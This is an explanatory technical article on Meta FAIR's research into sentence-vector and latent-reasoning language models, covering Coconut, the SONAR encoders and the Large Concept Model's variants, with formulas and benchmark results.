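# Meta FAIR's research on language models that predict sentence vectors or reason in hidden states

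## Tokens, hidden states and sentence vectors

A language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly all the well-known ones work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, built several models that work differently. Some predict a whole sentence at once, as a list of numbers. Some do their intermediate reasoning in such lists without writing it out. Others read and write ordinary text but split it up differently or learn from a different training signal.

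### From text to token and back

Suppose a language model has read the first four words of "The ferry leaves at noon". A tokenizer, a separate piece of software, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up each number in a table and gets an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In this version of GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, and training sets all of them.

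The four embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer layers, twelve in small GPT-2. Each layer updates the vector at every position, first using attention to mix in information from earlier positions and then running each vector through a small neural network. The vector for "at" starts out representing the word itself and ends up closer to a summary of what could follow "The ferry leaves at". Any vector the model computes along the way is a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last hidden state, which the top layer produces at the final position.

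Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the paper that introduced a system called Coconut, write the process in two lines. Eₜ is the sequence of embeddings up to position t, Hₜ holds the last hidden states for those positions, and hₜ is the final one:

Hₜ = Transformer(Eₜ)

next-token probabilities = softmax(W hₜ)

W is the output layer, with one row for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying it by hₜ gives one score per entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. "Noon" might get 0.3, "six" 0.2 and "dawn" 0.1. The software then either picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. In the same notation, the update in *Tyler* (2026) is Eₜ₊₁ = [Eₜ ; e(aₜ)]. The software appends the embedding of the chosen token aₜ to the input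 and runs the whole stack again.

### Chain of thought, and what it loses

A model can answer a maths problem straight away or write out the steps first, which researchers call chain of thought. They get a model to do this by prompting it to work step by step or by training it on worked solutions.

Writing tokens is usually thought to help because it adds depth. Within a single run, information only moves upward through the layers, so a twelve-layer model can chain at most twelve layer operations before it produces a token, however long the input is. Writing a token feeds the top layer's result back in at the bottom, which lets the chain continue. Hao and colleagues cite theoretical work by Guhao Feng and others on this point. A twelve-layer model that writes 25 tokens can chain about 300 layer operations.

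The researchers' own baselines fit the explanation. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-2 got 42.9% right with written steps (25 tokens on average) and 16.5% without. Adding blank "pause" tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in but carry nothing from the top layer back to the bottom, left accuracy at 16.4%. Differences in training could account for part of the gap, since only the model that writes its steps was trained on worked solutions.

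Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, though. If the hidden state after "leaves at" supported both "noon" and "six", and the software picked "noon", the next run's only new input is "noon". *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, says that the last hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or real uncertainty between them, and that decoding discards everything beyond the one word. This slightly overstates the loss for the whole model, because attention lets later positions use the vectors that lower layers computed at earlier positions, and some of the uncertainty may survive there. But only the output layer uses the last hidden state itself.

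*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers about 40,960, some 2,700 times as many. The figure for the hidden state is surely far too high, because it treats every bit as usable. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) more carefully counts only the values that the model can tell apart. If a vector has d independent coordinates, each with B such values, its capacity is d × log₂B bits, against log₂|V| for a token from a vocabulary of size |V|. By this formula, a vector needs only eight coordinates with four distinguishable values each to hold 16 bits, slightly more than the 15.6 bits of a choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The paper cautions that capacity is an upper limit, and that what a model gains depends on whether it learns to put useful information into the vector and read it out again.

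Coconut's answer is to skip the output layer during reasoning and append hₜ itself to the input where e(aₜ) would have gone.

### Vectors for whole sentences

An embedding can represent a whole sentence as well as a single token. An encoder can compress a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed size. If a matching decoder can turn that vector back into text, a model could in principle predict a document sentence by sentence without handling words, which is how the Large Concept Model works.

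The output layer needs a finite list of options to score, but there is no finite list of possible sentence vectors. One way around this is vector quantization. During training, the system learns a list of representative vectors, called a codebook. It then replaces each new vector with the nearest codebook entry, whose code number a model can predict much as it predicts a token. This introduces an error, which is the difference between the original vector and its replacement. One variant of the Large Concept Model uses this technique, as does a later FAIR method that compresses stretches of written reasoning into codes.

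### Two complaints about tokens

Hao and colleagues object that a transformer reasoning in tokens does nearly the same amount of computation for every token. They argue that most tokens in a written solution only keep the prose fluent, while a few need real planning, but they don't report how many tokens are of each kind. The closest work they cite is by Aman Madaan and Amir Yazdanbakhsh, who in 2022 sorted the tokens in chains of thought into symbols, patterns and text and used the result to shorten the chains.

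Tokens that only make the text fluent may still help the model reason, because each one gives it another position to compute in. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that even meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, can help on problems that split into parallel parts.

The other complaint is that tokens are too small a unit. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) argue that people plan above the level of words. Their example is a researcher preparing a fifteen-minute talk, who outlines a flow of ideas instead of scripting each word. If she gives the talk again, perhaps in another language, the flow stays the same even though the words change. They make similar points about outlining a paper before writing it and remembering which part of a long document to search. This is plausible, but they argue from examples and cite no study of human planning. They also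 concede that ordinary models may learn some hierarchy of this kind implicitly, but hypothesize that an explicit one works better.

The researchers also argue that predicting sentence vectors reduces computation. At 10 to 20 tokens per sentence, a sequence of sentences is at least ten times shorter than the same text in tokens. In a standard transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so making the sequence ten times shorter reduces that computation roughly a hundredfold.

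### The evidence from neuroscience

In the Coconut paper, Hao and colleagues write that neuroimaging has "consistently shown" the human brain's language network to be largely inactive during reasoning. They cite five studies, three of them led by the neuroscientist Martin Monti.

For one of the three, *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) scanned fifteen volunteers as they judged whether arguments were valid. Some arguments depended on logical connectives ("If both X and Z then not Y", therefore "If Y then either not X or not Z"). Others depended on grammar ("It was X that Y saw Z take", therefore "Z was seen by Y taking X"). As a baseline, the volunteers judged whether the same kinds of sentence were grammatical. Compared with that baseline, the grammar-based inferences activated the classic language areas, including Broca's and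 Wernicke's. The logical inferences activated two regions of prefrontal cortex but not the language areas.

The other studies support the same conclusion. Monti, Osherson and colleagues, in *Functional neuroanatomy of deductive inference*, varied the difficulty of the deduction while holding the difficulty of the language constant. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012), in *Thought Beyond Language*, reported a dissociation between algebra and natural language, and Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene described a separate network for mathematical knowledge in 2019. In the fifth study, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) located the language areas in each participant by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. Only one of those areas responded to arithmetic, working memory or cognitive control tasks, according to *The role of domain-general cognitive control in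 language comprehension*.

The Coconut paper also claims that language evolved to suit communication, relying on a review by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. The review adds evidence from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and solve logic problems.

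The word "consistently" overstates what was known in 2024. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, a meta-analysis, found that deduction involves the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, and its results conflict with Monti's language-independent account. But it could not separate reasoning from reading the premises beforehand. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* links damage in left-hemisphere language areas to worse reasoning, but warns that distinct networks may simply overlap there. Watumull disagrees on theoretical grounds, arguing in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and isn't "for" communication or anything else.

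Newer evidence strengthens the argument Hao and colleagues relied on. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out that the language task in the 2009 experiment also engages brain areas that respond to mental effort in general, which makes the contrast harder to interpret. In their own scans, harder syllogisms produced no more activity in the language network than easier ones, and working out a rule for transforming lists of numbers produced a response several times weaker than the response to sentences. Two men with profound aphasia worked out 19 of 25 and 39 of 40 such rules, in line with healthy controls. Two patients is a small sample, but people with language damage this severe are rare.

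The premise about human brains looks fairly solid for adults and for formal reasoning, but the inference from it to language models is much weaker. An ordinary transformer already computes in hidden states and has to put into words only the result it carries from one run to the next. Kean and colleagues allow that words, digits and diagrams can help people by holding intermediate results outside the head, and chain of thought does much the same for a model. The brain studies show that reasoning without language is possible, but they don't show whether a given model would reason better that way.

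### The works and what each one changes

FAIR dates from 2013, when Yann LeCun set it up as Facebook's AI lab. His view that machines should learn by predicting abstract representations is part of the background to several of these projects, which came from different teams:

- August 2023: SONAR, the sentence encoder and decoder behind the Large Concept Model. Paul-Ambroise Duquenne, Holger Schwenk and Benoît Sagot, of Meta and the French institute Inria.
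- February 2024: Searchformer, a transformer that learns from written records of a search algorithm at work. Lucas Lehnert and colleagues, FAIR.
- October 2024: Dualformer, which trains on reasoning records with parts randomly removed. DiJia Su and colleagues, FAIR.
- December 2024: Coconut. Shibo Hao and colleagues, FAIR and UC San Diego.
- December 2024: the Large Concept Model. Loïc Barrault and a team of twenty in all, FAIR.
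- December 2024: the Byte Latent Transformer, which groups raw bytes and needs no tokenizer. Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues, FAIR, the University of Washington and the University of Chicago.
- February 2025: latent tokens, learned codes that stand for stretches of written reasoning. DiJia Su and colleagues, Meta, UC Berkeley and University College London.
- February 2025: CoCoMix, which has a model predict features of another model's hidden states during pretraining. Jihoon Tack and colleagues, FAIR, the Korean university KAIST and UC San Diego.
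- September 2025: LLM-JEPA, which adds an embedding-prediction term to ordinary training. Hai Huang of Atlassian, LeCun (listed under New York University, though still Meta's chief AI scientist) and Randall Balestriero of Brown University.

These projects change different parts of how language models work. The Large Concept Model changes the unit of prediction from a token to a sentence. The Byte Latent Transformer changes the unit of processing but still outputs text byte by byte. Coconut uses tokens for questions and answers but hidden states for the reasoning in between. Latent tokens also change the medium of reasoning, but they use discrete codes. LLM-JEPA changes the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and the finished model generates tokens as before. CoCoMix changes the loss and also feeds its predicted features back into the hidden states. Searchformer and Dualformer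 still reason in written tokens and mostly aim to use fewer of them.

Evidence for one kind of change is therefore weak evidence for another. Good results from Coconut on logic puzzles, for example, wouldn't show that the sentence is a good unit for writing summaries. The approaches also differ in what a person can inspect. A Large Concept Model's prediction is meant to decode into a readable sentence, whereas Hao and colleagues state that the hidden states Coconut feeds back are not intended to map back to language.

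## SONAR, a sentence encoder that can be decoded back to text

SONAR supplies the Large Concept Model with its sentence vectors. Unlike most systems that turn sentences into vectors, usually for search or classification, it also has a decoder that can turn the vectors back into text. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) trained an encoder and a decoder for the same 200 languages and tested them on translation and on finding matching sentences across languages. SONAR's vectors were later used to predict the next sentence of a document, though its training did little to prepare them for this.

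### One vector between encoder and decoder

SONAR began as the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's translation model NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), which has a 24-layer encoder and a 24-layer decoder. NLLB's encoder outputs one vector per token, so longer sentences produce more vectors. The decoder can use all of them through cross-attention as it generates the translation.

Duquenne and colleagues removed that access. They averaged the encoder's output vectors into one vector (mean pooling), and the decoder could attend only to this average at every step. The vector has 1,024 numbers (Tsiamas, Dale and Costa-jussà, 2025, *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling*), whether the sentence has five words or forty. The SONAR team also tried taking the largest value in each coordinate instead of the average, but this produced a different range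 of values from NLLB's and worse results. Using only the vector at the end-of-sentence token made training unstable.

### Three losses and what each prevents

The main training task is still translation. The encoder reads a sentence in one language and the decoder writes it in another. This encourages the encoder to give translations similar vectors, because decoding is easier when the French and Swahili versions of a sentence are close together. It doesn't guarantee this, however, because a deep decoder can learn to turn two distant vectors into the same English sentence.

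So the researchers added a mean squared error (MSE) term, which penalizes the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. On its own, this term could be reduced to zero by giving every sentence the same vector, a useless solution called collapse. The translation task prevents this because the decoder can't produce the right translations if every sentence has the same vector.

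A third term is meant to preserve the details of the wording. The obvious way to do this is to make the model reproduce its own input. That turned out to be too easy. The model learned to copy almost perfectly, but it did so by storing each language's wording in its own way, and the languages drifted apart. The researchers switched to denoising, where the model has to restore a sentence from a corrupted version and so can't just copy. They also gave it a very small weight:

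L = L(translation) + 0.1 · L(MSE) + 0.01 · L(denoising)

Their comparison of the alternatives, averaged over 200 languages, shows the trade-offs. BLEU scores an output from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference text. The search error, xsim++, is the percentage of sentences whose nearest English vector is not the correct translation. The test is hard because the candidates include decoys, such as the correct translation with one name or number changed.

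| Training objective | Translation into English (BLEU) | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Search error (xsim++, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 33.2 | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Translation + copying | 17.6 | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| Translation + denoising (weight 0.1) | 31.6 | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Translation + MSE | 31.7 | 27.2 | 14.3 |
| All three (SONAR) | 32.9 | 32.4 | 15.2 |
| SONAR with retrained decoder | 32.7 | 41.7 | 15.2 |

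Although the researchers rejected that model, its copying result shows that 1,024 numbers can hold nearly all the wording of a typical sentence. If the finished SONAR loses details, the cause is therefore mostly its training objective rather than the size of the vector.

For the last row, Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder for another 50,000 steps. They picked random points on the line between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector, and trained the decoder to produce the translation from each point. Reconstruction rose by 9.3 BLEU with the same vectors, so the first decoder had not used all the information in them.

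### Search, translation and reconstruction

SONAR's xsim++ error was 9.3% on the 98 languages it shares with two older encoders, compared with 15.4% for LaBSE and 27.5% for LASER3. Its translations were slightly worse than NLLB's, as expected given that NLLB's decoder has access to every token. The gap was 2.5 BLEU into English and 3.3 out of English. On COMET, a learned score that agrees better with human judges than BLEU does, the gap was at most one point in either direction.

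The reconstruction score of 41.7 is low partly because it is an average over 200 languages and BLEU penalizes paraphrase. In English, the original decoder scores about 80 on sentences from the same benchmark. The paper gives one long example about Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. The decoder kept every name but changed "chair" to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". Duquenne and colleagues also caution that a decoder is itself a language model and may add details that the vector doesn't contain. This makes a good reconstruction weaker evidence of what the vector contains.

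### Fitting speech to the finished space

After completing the text space, the researchers added speech through teacher-student training. The teacher was the frozen text encoder, and the student was a speech encoder initialized from w2v-BERT, a model pretrained on audio. They trained the student to match its vector for each recording to the teacher's vector for the written transcript, again with a squared-error loss. Collapse isn't a danger because the teacher's vectors are fixed. Averaging worked badly for audio, so the researchers used a small attention network for pooling instead, which raised French-to-English speech translation from 25.2 to 33.3 BLEU.

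The student was trained without translations, but its vectors land near those of the transcripts, so the existing text decoder can decode them into any of its languages. Across 37 spoken languages, translation into English averaged 25.3 BLEU, compared with 24.5 for OpenAI's Whisper large v2, which was trained directly on speech translation. SONAR did much better than Whisper on Swahili (23.5 against 7.6) and worse on Korean (17.1 against 24.2). V-SONAR later extended the same text space to images and video.

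### How much the language still shows

Tsiamas and colleagues averaged the SONAR vectors of a sentence and its translation, both in non-English languages, and decoded the average into English. When both languages had little training data, the COMET score rose from about 0.79 for either vector alone to 0.86 for the average. When both had plenty, it barely changed, from about 0.94 to 0.944. If SONAR vectors depended only on meaning, the two vectors would be identical and averaging them would change nothing. A plausible reading is that a vector for a language with little training data contains the meaning plus a sizeable error, some of which averaging cancels, while a vector for a language with plenty of data contains little error.

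They then trained new encoders to match these averages. On 63 languages, xsim++ error fell from 10.2% to 7.0% with an encoder that reads single characters. A token-based SONAR with the same retraining reached 7.5%, so most of the gain came from the retraining.

*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared SONAR's internal activations for the same sentences, written and spoken, in 30 languages. For most languages, the activations for a written sentence were more similar to those for its recording than to those for its translations. Seamless and SALMONN, which lack SONAR's explicit alignment training, mostly showed the opposite. Text and speech activations were less similar in languages with little data, and activations for different languages were less similar in speech than in text.

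This fits SONAR's training, in which speech encoders learned only to match the transcript's vector, while the objective of bringing translations together competed with others. The similarity measure in this study is unaffected by linear stretching and rotation, though, so a high score doesn't guarantee that two vectors are close together. The averaging experiment is more direct evidence of closeness.

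### Fragility

A decoder that works well on the vectors of real sentences may still fail on vectors that come from a model. A predicted vector will almost always be a little off from that of any real sentence. Barrault and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the text degrades when they disturb the vector. For a text fragment w with vector x, they define:

x′ = denormalize(√(1−α) · normalize(x) + √α · ε)

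fragility(w) = −E[score(w, decode(x′))]

Here ε is a vector of Gaussian noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. Normalizing subtracts each coordinate's median and divides by its interquartile range, so the noise affects all coordinates on a comparable scale. The score measures how similar the decoded text is to the original. E averages over noise vectors and noise levels, and the minus sign makes low similarity count as high fragility.

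At α = 0.1, the mixture keeps about 95% of the normalized vector and adds noise at about 32% strength. At α = 0.9, the proportions are reversed, so the vector is mostly noise. The average over the whole range is therefore good for comparing sentences, but less useful for estimating the damage from a small prediction error.

Barrault and colleagues sampled 50 million text fragments and added noise to each one's SONAR vector at nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared the decoded text with the original using BLEU and a similarity score from an unrelated encoder, mGTE. BLEU fell faster as the noise increased, which suggests that exact wording is lost before general meaning.

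The scores varied widely between fragments, partly because of their length. Long sentences lose only 1 to 2% in reconstruction without noise, but with noise they degrade much faster than short ones. The researchers warn that allowing sentences of more than 250 characters could be extremely challenging for both SONAR and the Large Concept Model. Splitting long sentences doesn't always help, because a split in the wrong place can leave pieces that are more fragile than the original.

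The most fragile 5% were mainly hyperlinks, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that mixes languages. Short technical phrases tended to be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR's training data contained little of this material or that its tokenizer fails on it. Such text is probably also harder to recover from an imprecise vector. If the vector for "The ferry leaves at noon" is slightly off, the patterns of English that the decoder has learned still narrow down what the sentence could be. A booking reference has no such patterns, and any wrong character makes it a different reference. The researchers concede that the factual accuracy of fragile sentences "may easily be compromised".

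The researchers also tried giving fragile sentences less weight when training a Large Concept Model. Its predictions became slightly better at identifying the vector of the true next sentence, but the text it produced fitted the preceding sentences a little less well. They left the weighting out of their later models.

### A decoder trained on noisy vectors

Retraining the decoder helped more. Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned an English decoder on a sample of the Large Concept Model's training text, adding noise to the vectors with the same formula. Reconstruction BLEU rose from 75.7 to 87.5 on C4, a large collection of web text. It also rose from 75.9 to 87.6 on news articles, from 70.5 to 85.6 on Project Gutenberg books, and from 79.5 to 88.0 on FLORES, the translation benchmark the SONAR team had used. As noise increased, the new decoder's output also degraded much more slowly than the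 old one's.

Some of the fragility was therefore in the decoder, not the vectors. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the noise, because the new decoder was also trained on extra English text of the right kind, and the researchers don't report a version trained on that text without noise. The gain was smallest on FLORES, whose sentences are probably closest to SONAR's original training data, which hints that the extra text contributed to the improvement. A better decoder also can't change where the encoder puts a sentence.

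### Near-paraphrases and everything else

SONAR was trained on translation pairs, most of them short. The MSE term pulls the vectors of each pair together, so a sentence's French translation ends up close to it, and a paraphrase such as "The boat departs at midday" usually does too. For two sentences that aren't translations of each other, the training only requires that the decoder can tell them apart.

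"Please buy your ticket before boarding" might well follow the ferry sentence in a leaflet, but nothing in SONAR's losses rewards the encoder for placing it closer to the ferry sentence than it places a sentence about tax law. The encoder probably does so to some extent anyway, because sentences with shared words and subjects tend to produce similar activations, though the training doesn't guarantee it. Barrault and colleagues list this among the limitations of their approach. SONAR preserves what they call local geometry, while next-sentence prediction needs meaningful distances across the whole space.

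Search benchmarks can't reveal the problem because they only test which vector is nearest. Even the decoys in xsim++ are near-copies of the right answer, so an encoder could get a perfect score while placing loosely related sentences at random.

### Omnilingual SONAR

In March 2026 FAIR published a successor, *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose language model from Meta, instead of a translation model. They first trained an encoder and decoder on ordinary translation with full cross-attention, then restricted the decoder to a single vector. That vector still has 1,024 numbers, but it comes from a special token at the start of the sentence rather than from an average.

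The most important change is to the term that aligns translations. In place of MSE, Janeiro and colleagues use a contrastive loss:

L = −log [ e^(s(x,y)−m) / ( e^(s(x,y)−m) + Σ e^(s(x,yₙ)) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors multiplied by 100, y is the translation of x, and the yₙ are other sentences in the same training batch. The margin m makes the task a little harder. The loss is low only if x is clearly closer to y than to any yₙ, so training pushes x away from the other sentences as well as pulling it toward its translation. In a short comparison run, replacing MSE with this loss cut xsim++ error from 12.5% to 9.0%. The decoder was still needed, since the contrastive loss without it gave an error of 16.2%.

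A further stage reduced the error to 7.1% by adding near-copies with altered meanings, written by a larger Llama model. One near-copy of "It was carrying a special mission unit" was "It was not carrying a special mission unit". The training data also included mathematical expressions and code from seven programming languages, all paired with plain-language descriptions.

The team first built this space for 200 languages, then used teacher-student training to extend it to more than 4,200 language varieties. A single speech encoder covers 177 spoken languages, whereas the original SONAR needed a separate encoder for each language.

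| Test | SONAR | Omnilingual SONAR |
|---|---|---|
| Search error with decoys, 201 languages (FLORES) | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| Search error, 1,560 languages (Bible) | 68.7% | 3.9% |
| Search error, 177 languages (BOUQuET) | 32.2% | 16.4% |
| Speech-to-text search error with decoys, 36 languages | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| Translation into English, FLORES (chrF++, higher is better) | 52.9 | 55.4 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings (×100) | 70.8 | 82.2 |

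The Bible result shows the largest improvement but is the least representative, because the original SONAR had no training in most of those languages and the new model's training data includes other Bible text. On BOUQuET, which covers several domains, the error halved. The translation result is more surprising, because NLLB's 3.3-billion-parameter version, which has access to every token, scores 55.8 on the same test. By this measure, compressing a sentence into a single vector now loses almost no translation quality.

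The new vectors also depend less on the language a sentence is written in. Janeiro and colleagues trained a topic classifier on French sentences and applied it to 199 other languages. On average, it kept 92.3% of its French accuracy with SONAR's vectors and 99.4% with the new ones.

Progress on loosely related sentences is harder to judge. The most relevant measure is the correlation with human ratings, because people rate sentence pairs on a scale instead of picking out a translation. SONAR scored lowest of the models compared, and its successor scores almost as high as the general-purpose encoders, which range from 82.5 to 84.7. But these ratings measure similarity in meaning, and the next sentence in a document usually says something different.

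The contrastive loss also probably doesn't push away many sentences that are moderately similar to x. To avoid pushing away valid paraphrases, the team used the old SONAR to screen each batch and dropped any sentence at least half as similar to x as the true translation is. The loss still pushes away unrelated sentences and deliberate near-copies.

The code and mathematics data should reduce fragility for some of the material that SONAR handled worst, although code differs from hyperlinks and serial numbers. Pushing near-copies apart might also leave more room for error around each sentence. The benchmarks in the table can't confirm either effect, because they use the encoder's vectors without disturbing them. Janeiro and colleagues describe the decoder's final training as more of the same translation task and mention no added noise, so a model that predicts these vectors may still need its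 own decoder trained with noise.

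## How the Large Concept Model predicts the next sentence

The Large Concept Model (LCM) treats a document as a sequence of SONAR vectors, one per sentence, and predicts each vector from the ones before it. Barrault and colleagues call a sentence represented this way a concept. They kept SONAR's encoder and decoder frozen and trained only the predictor between them. LeCun's JEPA models, by contrast, learn the embedding space and the predictor at the same time.

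A sentence can have many good continuations, and the model has no finite list of them to score. The team built five versions of the predictor that handle this problem in different ways. Each has about 1.6 billion trainable parameters.

### From document to vectors and back

The first step is to split the text into sentences. The researchers compared SpaCy, which uses rules, with Segment any Text (SaT), a learned model that estimates the probability of a sentence boundary at each token and so handles missing punctuation and capitals better. They ran both on 10,000 documents, about 500,000 sentences, then encoded each piece with SONAR, decoded it and measured how closely the result matched the original wording. Both programs did markedly worse without a length limit, especially on sentences of more than 250 characters. With a limit of 200 characters, SaT did slightly but consistently better,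 and the team chose it. SaT splits a sentence that is too long at the next most probable boundary, so a "concept" is sometimes only part of a sentence.

The average piece had 88 characters and 27 tokens, more than the 10 to 20 tokens the researchers assume when they compare sequence lengths. Because the encoder never changes, they could encode the whole training set once and store the vectors. The vectors took 15 to 20 times as much space as the text, but a GPU can load more than 20,000 of them per second and can compute only 300 to 400.

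To predict the next sentence, the simplest version of the model uses one layer to normalize each vector and map its 1,024 numbers to the 2,048 that the transformer uses. The transformer mixes in information from earlier sentences, and a final layer maps the result back to a SONAR vector. SONAR's decoder then turns this vector into text in any language it supports. The model can add the predicted vector directly to its input and continue without decoding the sentence and encoding it again, but any error in the vector then stays in the input.

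A token model stops when it produces a special end token. The LCM has no such token, so the researchers added the sentence "End of text." to every training document. Generation stops when the predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector of that sentence. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.) It also stops when the new vector has a similarity above 0.9 with the previous one. This ends repetitive loops, but it would presumably also cut short a text that repeats a line on purpose.

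### Base-LCM and the midpoint problem

Base-LCM, the simplest version, makes one prediction per sentence and learns by squared error. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the sentence vectors of a document and f is the model, the loss is

L = Σₙ ‖f(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) − xₙ‖²

averaged over the training documents. This is a natural choice when there is one right answer, but it goes wrong when there are several.

Suppose that "The ferry leaves at noon" has two equally likely continuations, "Boarding starts at eleven" and "All later sailings are cancelled", and that their vectors are exact opposites, v and −v. If the model predicts p, its expected loss is

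½‖p − v‖² + ½‖p + v‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖v‖²

The average loss is smallest when p is zero, the midpoint between the two vectors, where it equals ‖v‖². If the model predicts v instead, the loss is zero half the time and 4‖v‖² the other half, for an average of 2‖v‖². Training therefore pushes the model towards the midpoint, which matches neither sentence. The decoder will still produce text from that vector, but the text may be unrelated to ferries.

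Real text has far more than two possible continuations, and they are rarely exact opposites, but the best prediction under squared error is still the average of all the possible next vectors, weighted by their probabilities. A token model avoids this averaging because it can give "boarding" and "all" a probability of 0.5 each and then pick one.

### Diffusion

Image generators face the same difficulty, since many different pictures fit the prompt "a harbour at dusk" and their average is a blur. Many of them use diffusion, which Barrault and colleagues adapted for sentence vectors. During training, the software takes the vector of the true next sentence, x⁰, and mixes it with random noise ε:

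xᵗ = αₜ x⁰ + σₜ ε, with αₜ² + σₜ² = 1

Here t runs from 0, which is the clean vector, to 1, which is pure noise. This is the same mixture as in the fragility test, except that αₜ² here corresponds to 1 − α there. The model receives the noisy vector, the noise level and the preceding sentences, and it learns to recover the clean vector:

L = E ‖x⁰ − μ(xᵗ, t, context)‖²

where μ is the model's prediction and E averages over sentences, noise and noise levels.

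To generate a sentence, the software starts from random noise and uses the model to predict the clean vector. It moves the noisy vector part of the way towards that prediction, which makes it slightly less noisy, and repeats the process at the lower noise level.

The loss is still a squared error, so it isn't obvious why this avoids the midpoint. The ferry example, reduced to a single number, shows why. Let the two continuations be +1 and −1. The best possible prediction of the clean value, given a noisy value xᵗ, then works out as

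tanh(αₜ xᵗ / σₜ²)

At pure noise αₜ is zero, so the prediction is 0, as in Base-LCM, but it can change as the noise is removed. Suppose the noisy value is 0.5. When αₜ² is 0.1, most of the value is noise, and the best prediction is about 0.17, a slight lean towards +1. When αₜ² is 0.9, the same value gives a prediction above 0.999. A small random lean therefore grows as the noise falls, until the process settles on one continuation, and a different random start can lead to the other.

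The noise schedule sets how αₜ falls as t rises. The team's default was the cosine schedule, under which αₜ² is about one half at the midpoint:

αₜ² = f(t)/f(0), with f(t) = cos²( (t + 0.008)/1.008 · π/2 )

The models trained with 100 noise levels, but generation stepped through only 40 of them, starting from the noisiest. More steps made the sentences fit the context better, with diminishing returns. The results were also sensitive to the strength of the starting noise, which worked best at 0.5 to 0.7 times the strength used in training. Stronger starting noise usually produced longer sentences.

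Barrault and colleagues also borrowed a technique called classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the context. In about 15% of training cases they hid the preceding sentences, so the model also learned what sentences look like in general. During generation it makes both predictions, and the software combines them:

guided prediction = u + g (c − u)

Here u is the prediction without context, c is the prediction with context, and g is the guidance scale. The difference c − u is the context's contribution. At g = 1 the result is c, and at the team's default of g = 3 the contribution is tripled. The paper states the rule for gradients of log-probability, but the two forms are equivalent for this kind of model. A higher g produced sentences that fitted the preceding text better, but they also repeated more of it and were further from the true next sentence.

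### One tower or two

The One-Tower model is a single 32-layer transformer. Its input is the clean vectors of the preceding sentences followed by the noisy vector. To train on every sentence of a document at once, the team interleaved clean and noisy copies of the vectors and let each noisy vector attend only to the clean vectors before it.

In the Two-Tower model, a 5-layer contextualizer processes the preceding sentences. A 13-layer denoiser then removes noise from the noisy vector, using cross-attention to draw on the contextualizer's output. The noise level determines how each denoiser layer scales and shifts its inputs and how much it changes the vector.

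*Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, a summary posted on a web forum, points out that Two-Tower needs less computation than One-Tower because its contextualizer runs only once per sentence. One-Tower puts the new vector through 32 layers 40 times, for 1,280 layer passes. Two-Tower runs its 5 contextualizer layers once and its other 13 layers 40 times, for 525. The real saving is smaller than the difference in layer passes, because the two models have about the same number of parameters and Two-Tower's 18 layers must therefore be larger on average. The researchers say they later scaled up Two-Tower because its shallow contextualizer uses less memory when the context is long.

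### Quantized versions

The two quantized models, called Quant-LCM, return to choosing from finite lists. Barrault and colleagues tried this because, although SONAR vectors are continuous, the possible sentences up to a given length are a finite set of separate points. Choosing from a list also lets a user control the randomness of the output with the same settings as in a token model.

A single codebook would have to be impossibly large, so the team used residual quantization, which approximates a vector in stages. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the vector. The second supplies the entry nearest to what remains after subtracting the first, and so on, so that

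x ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆₄

Each of the 64 codebooks has 8,192 (2¹³) entries, so encoding a sentence takes 64 × 13 = 832 bits, about a twentieth of the 16,384 bits that a stored SONAR vector occupies. With all 64 codebooks, decoding reached about 70% of the BLEU score for the original vectors. A decoder fine-tuned on quantized vectors did better.

The quantized code is less compact than ordinary text. An average sentence has 27 tokens, which at about 16 bits each encode it without loss in about 430 bits. The quantized model also makes 64 choices per sentence, compared with 27 for a token model.

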